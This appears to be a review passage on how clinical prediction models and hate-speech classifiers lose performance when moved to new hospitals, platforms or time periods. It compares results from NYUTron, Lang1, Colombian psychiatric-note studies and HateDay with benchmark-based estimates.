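NYUTron is a BERT-style model with 109 million weights that predicts what will happen to hospital patients. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, pretrained it on 7.25 million notes from four NYU Langone Health hospitals in New York. They then fine-tuned it to predict from a discharge note whether the patient would be readmitted within 30 days.

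AUC here is the chance that the model gave a higher risk estimate to a patient who returned than to one who did not. It was 84.1% on notes from the same period as the training data, 80.2% on later notes and 78.7% when the model ran live from January to April 2022. Most of the drop had therefore already appeared in the test on later notes.

In live use, the model identified 82% of the patients who returned, but only 21% of those it flagged did return. These figures imply that it flagged about 45% of all discharges. The trial was observational, so it does not show whether acting on the predictions would have helped patients.

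Jiang, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on notes from either the Manhattan or the Brooklyn hospital and tested them on both. Models did better at each hospital when fine-tuned on that hospital's notes, whichever hospital's notes they had been pretrained on.

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, compared results at all four hospitals. They started from NYUTron's pretrained weights and used admission notes, which contain less information about the stay. The table shows AUC on later notes.

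| Hospital | Labelled training notes | Fine-tuned on all four hospitals | Fine-tuned on this hospital only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 73.0 | 73.2 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 69.9 | 71.6 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 51.2 | 57.2 |

At the fourth hospital, the shared model did little better than guessing, and local fine-tuning closed only a small part of the gap. Rahman and colleagues mainly link the poor results at the two small hospitals to a lack of training data. But the third hospital had only slightly more data and did far better. The fourth hospital's AUC was 70.9 on notes from the training period, so something seems to have changed there over time.

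The fourth hospital's test set was probably small. If the hospital contributed the same share of notes to the test set as to the training set, it had about 440 later notes and 63 readmissions, which gives a margin of error of roughly 8 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop from 70.9 to 51.2, but it could explain the 6-point gain from local fine-tuning.

The shared model had trained on notes from every hospital, so the table doesn't show how well it would do at a new one. Although its overall AUC was 73.6, the model was almost useless at one site. Performance also varied with age. AUC was 80.8 for patients aged 18 to 35 and 64.8 for those over 60, who had supplied the most training notes.

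### Moving to another health system

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, tested Lang1, a later model from the same health system, at a more distant hospital. They pretrained it on web text and 80 billion tokens of NYU notes, then fine-tuned the version with 1 billion weights to predict readmission, using notes from either New York or a Boston hospital. They tested both models in Boston, and the one fine-tuned on New York notes scored 1.2 points of AUC lower, a small target drop.

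The comparison may understate the loss, because far fewer labelled notes were available from Boston. When the researchers repeated it with Llama 3.2, a general model of similar size, fine-tuning on New York notes gave results in Boston that were 2.5 points better than fine-tuning on Boston notes. They attribute this to the larger number of New York examples. A hospital with few labels may do better with another hospital's large dataset than with its own small one.

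In *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026) kept the labelling constant across two Colombian psychiatric hospitals by having the same team of clinicians mark symptoms such as hopelessness and delusions in Spanish notes from both. The researchers fine-tuned 11 open models on 1,477 documents from the first hospital and tested them at each. The table shows F1 for some of the models, averaged over 97 symptoms and related concepts.

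| Model | First hospital | Second hospital | Source drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Aya-35B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.16 |

Larger models generally lost less performance at the second hospital. Most of the losses came from missed symptoms rather than false alarms. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, found 76% of the symptoms at the first hospital and 58% at the second. Some of the drop may be due to the researchers using different sections of the notes at each hospital. They did not fine-tune on the second hospital's notes, so it is unclear how much of the loss training on local labels would recover.

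A drop in score is harder to interpret when the test sets may be labelled differently. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a classifier trained on patients' online inquiries to one hospital and tested on inquiries from a national platform. Its F1 fell from 0.680 to 0.582, while that of Qwen2.5-7B, prompted without examples, fell from 0.585 to 0.389. A zero-shot model has no training domain to move away from, so the platform set was probably harder or labelled differently. Either difference could also explain some of the trained classifier's drop. The paper instead presents Qwen's larger drop as evidence that domain shift hurts prompted models more.

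Performance losses can also be small. In *Improving drug identification in overdose death surveillance*, a BERT model pretrained on clinical text had an F1 of 0.998 on records like its training data and 0.966 on an external set, where ordinary BERT scored only 0.723. But clinical pretraining doesn't always help. *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers*, which studied the classification of messages from people with HIV, found that general models did better than clinical ones after fine-tuning.

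### Do prompted models do better on clinical text?

Large prompted models did worse than fine-tuned ones in these hospital studies. On five prediction tasks at NYU, including readmission, length of stay and insurance denial, the fine-tuned Lang1 had an average AUC of 85.2. DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters and was prompted without solved examples, averaged 72.5, and GPT-4o averaged 59.5. GPT-4o's score may be too low because the researchers had to estimate its probabilities by sampling answers.

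Predicting deaths in hospital was an exception, with DeepSeek R1 reaching 94.2, only 1.7 points below Lang1. Jiang, Chen and colleagues suspect that published medical literature covers the signs of approaching death well, while the web contains little about which of a hospital's insurance claims will be refused.

At the first hospital in Colombia, the best prompted model had an F1 of 0.60 without examples and 0.74 with up to five examples of each symptom, while the fine-tuned models scored between 0.75 and 0.86. Labels from the first hospital were also useful at the second, where every model did better after fine-tuning on the first hospital's notes than with a zero-shot prompt.

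These results differ from the recent benchmark comparisons, in which large prompted models usually beat small models fine-tuned on another domain. But the hospitals tested models that were old by late 2026, and privacy rules limited the Colombian study to models that could run locally, so the results do not show how current leading models would do.

### Private notes as a test of generalization

Hospital notes are mostly private, so a web crawl is unlikely to contain them. High scores on these notes are therefore good evidence that a model did not memorise the test items. They are weaker evidence that it can handle an unfamiliar kind of text, because the web contains related text such as medical papers, case reports and textbooks. NYUTron and Lang1 had also been pretrained on notes from the hospitals where they were tested.

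In the NYUTron study, models pretrained on web text, books or biomedical papers and then fine-tuned to predict readmission scored 2.4 to 3.2 points lower than NYUTron, about the same as a network that started from random weights. A model whose pretraining included notes from the University of Florida matched NYUTron when both were fine-tuned on all the data. Pretraining on another hospital's notes therefore seems to transfer well, but general pretraining helped little on this task.

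The Colombian results are more favourable to general models. None of the 11 models was built for psychiatric notes, and Spanish made up a small part of the pretraining data for some of them. Mistral-small reached 0.74 with a few examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning on fewer than 1,500 documents raised its score to 0.86.

Finding a symptom in a note mostly requires reading, which general pretraining teaches. Predicting readmission requires knowing which details of a note are associated with a later event, and Lang1 stayed near chance on such tasks throughout pretraining, even though its data included hospital notes. Private notes therefore provide fairly strong evidence that reading skills transfer to unseen documents, but not that the ability to predict outcomes does.

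### Hate speech on an ordinary day

Datasets for training hate-speech classifiers contain a far higher proportion of hateful posts than users normally write. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (*HateDay*, 2024) therefore drew random samples from all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022. Annotators labelled 240,000 tweets, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and found that 0.7% were hateful on average.

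Public hate speech classifiers had an average precision of 40% on existing research datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. Average precision summarises the share of flagged posts that are hateful across different flagging thresholds.

Much of this difference could arise because hateful posts are rarer on the platform, even if the classifier recognises each kind of post equally well. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 30% of posts are hateful, 87% of its flags are correct. If 0.7% are hateful, only 10% of its flags are correct. The fall from 40% to 9.4% is therefore a poor measure of transfer, but it shows that research scores are a weak guide to a classifier's usefulness on a platform.

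Some errors clearly involved the task itself. Almost a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful under the study's definition, which requires an attack on a group or on someone as a member of one. The random tweets also contained more political hate than research datasets usually do.

In Nigeria, a hate speech classifier trained on local tweets had an average precision of 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective, a widely used commercial tool. The guidelines for annotating the test tweets were partly based on the same definition of hate speech as the classifier's training labels, so the result doesn't show whether familiar text or familiar labelling helped the classifier. The result is also based on only about 60 hateful tweets.

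Prompting two 8-billion-parameter models did not solve the problem, and the prompted models usually did worse than trained classifiers. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) also argues that prompting doesn't remove the gap between datasets. But the evidence it cites mainly concerns accuracy on standard benchmarks and inconsistent moderation decisions, neither of which directly measures how performance changes when a model is moved to another platform.

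Larger or more broadly trained models look more promising. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) found that larger models transferred better after fine-tuning. *From Specialization to Generalization* reports substantial gains over BERT-style classifiers in new domains after fine-tuning on 36 English datasets. Neither result shows how many false alarms such a model would raise on a randomly chosen day's posts.

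For now, the public classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested are better suited to helping human moderators than to removing posts automatically. To catch more than 80% of hateful tweets, moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, which would be about 5.1 million a day for English. Reviewing 1% would catch only 20% to 40% of hateful tweets in most samples.

### How field losses compare with benchmark losses

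F1 fell by 2 to 16 points between the two Colombian hospitals, which is within the range of losses on benchmarks that were not built to be difficult, such as GLUE-X and the seven tasks of Calderon and colleagues. In both settings, larger fine-tuned models also have an advantage, and local labels help when there are enough of them.

Ordinary benchmarks less reliably predict how much performance drops for particular groups or sites, and how well a model handles rare categories. For instance, the toxicity scores in BOSS do not measure how many flags would be correct on a platform where fewer than 1% of posts are hateful.

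The field evidence comes from few places. Two hospitals in Colombia and one health system in New York cannot represent hospitals in general, and the New York teams tested models built within their own institution. Hospitals may also be less likely to publish a study of a model that failed when moved to a new setting. *WILDS* and BOSS have the opposite bias, because their developers looked for large drops in performance. Typical losses may therefore be larger than in the published hospital results and smaller than on the hardest benchmarks.
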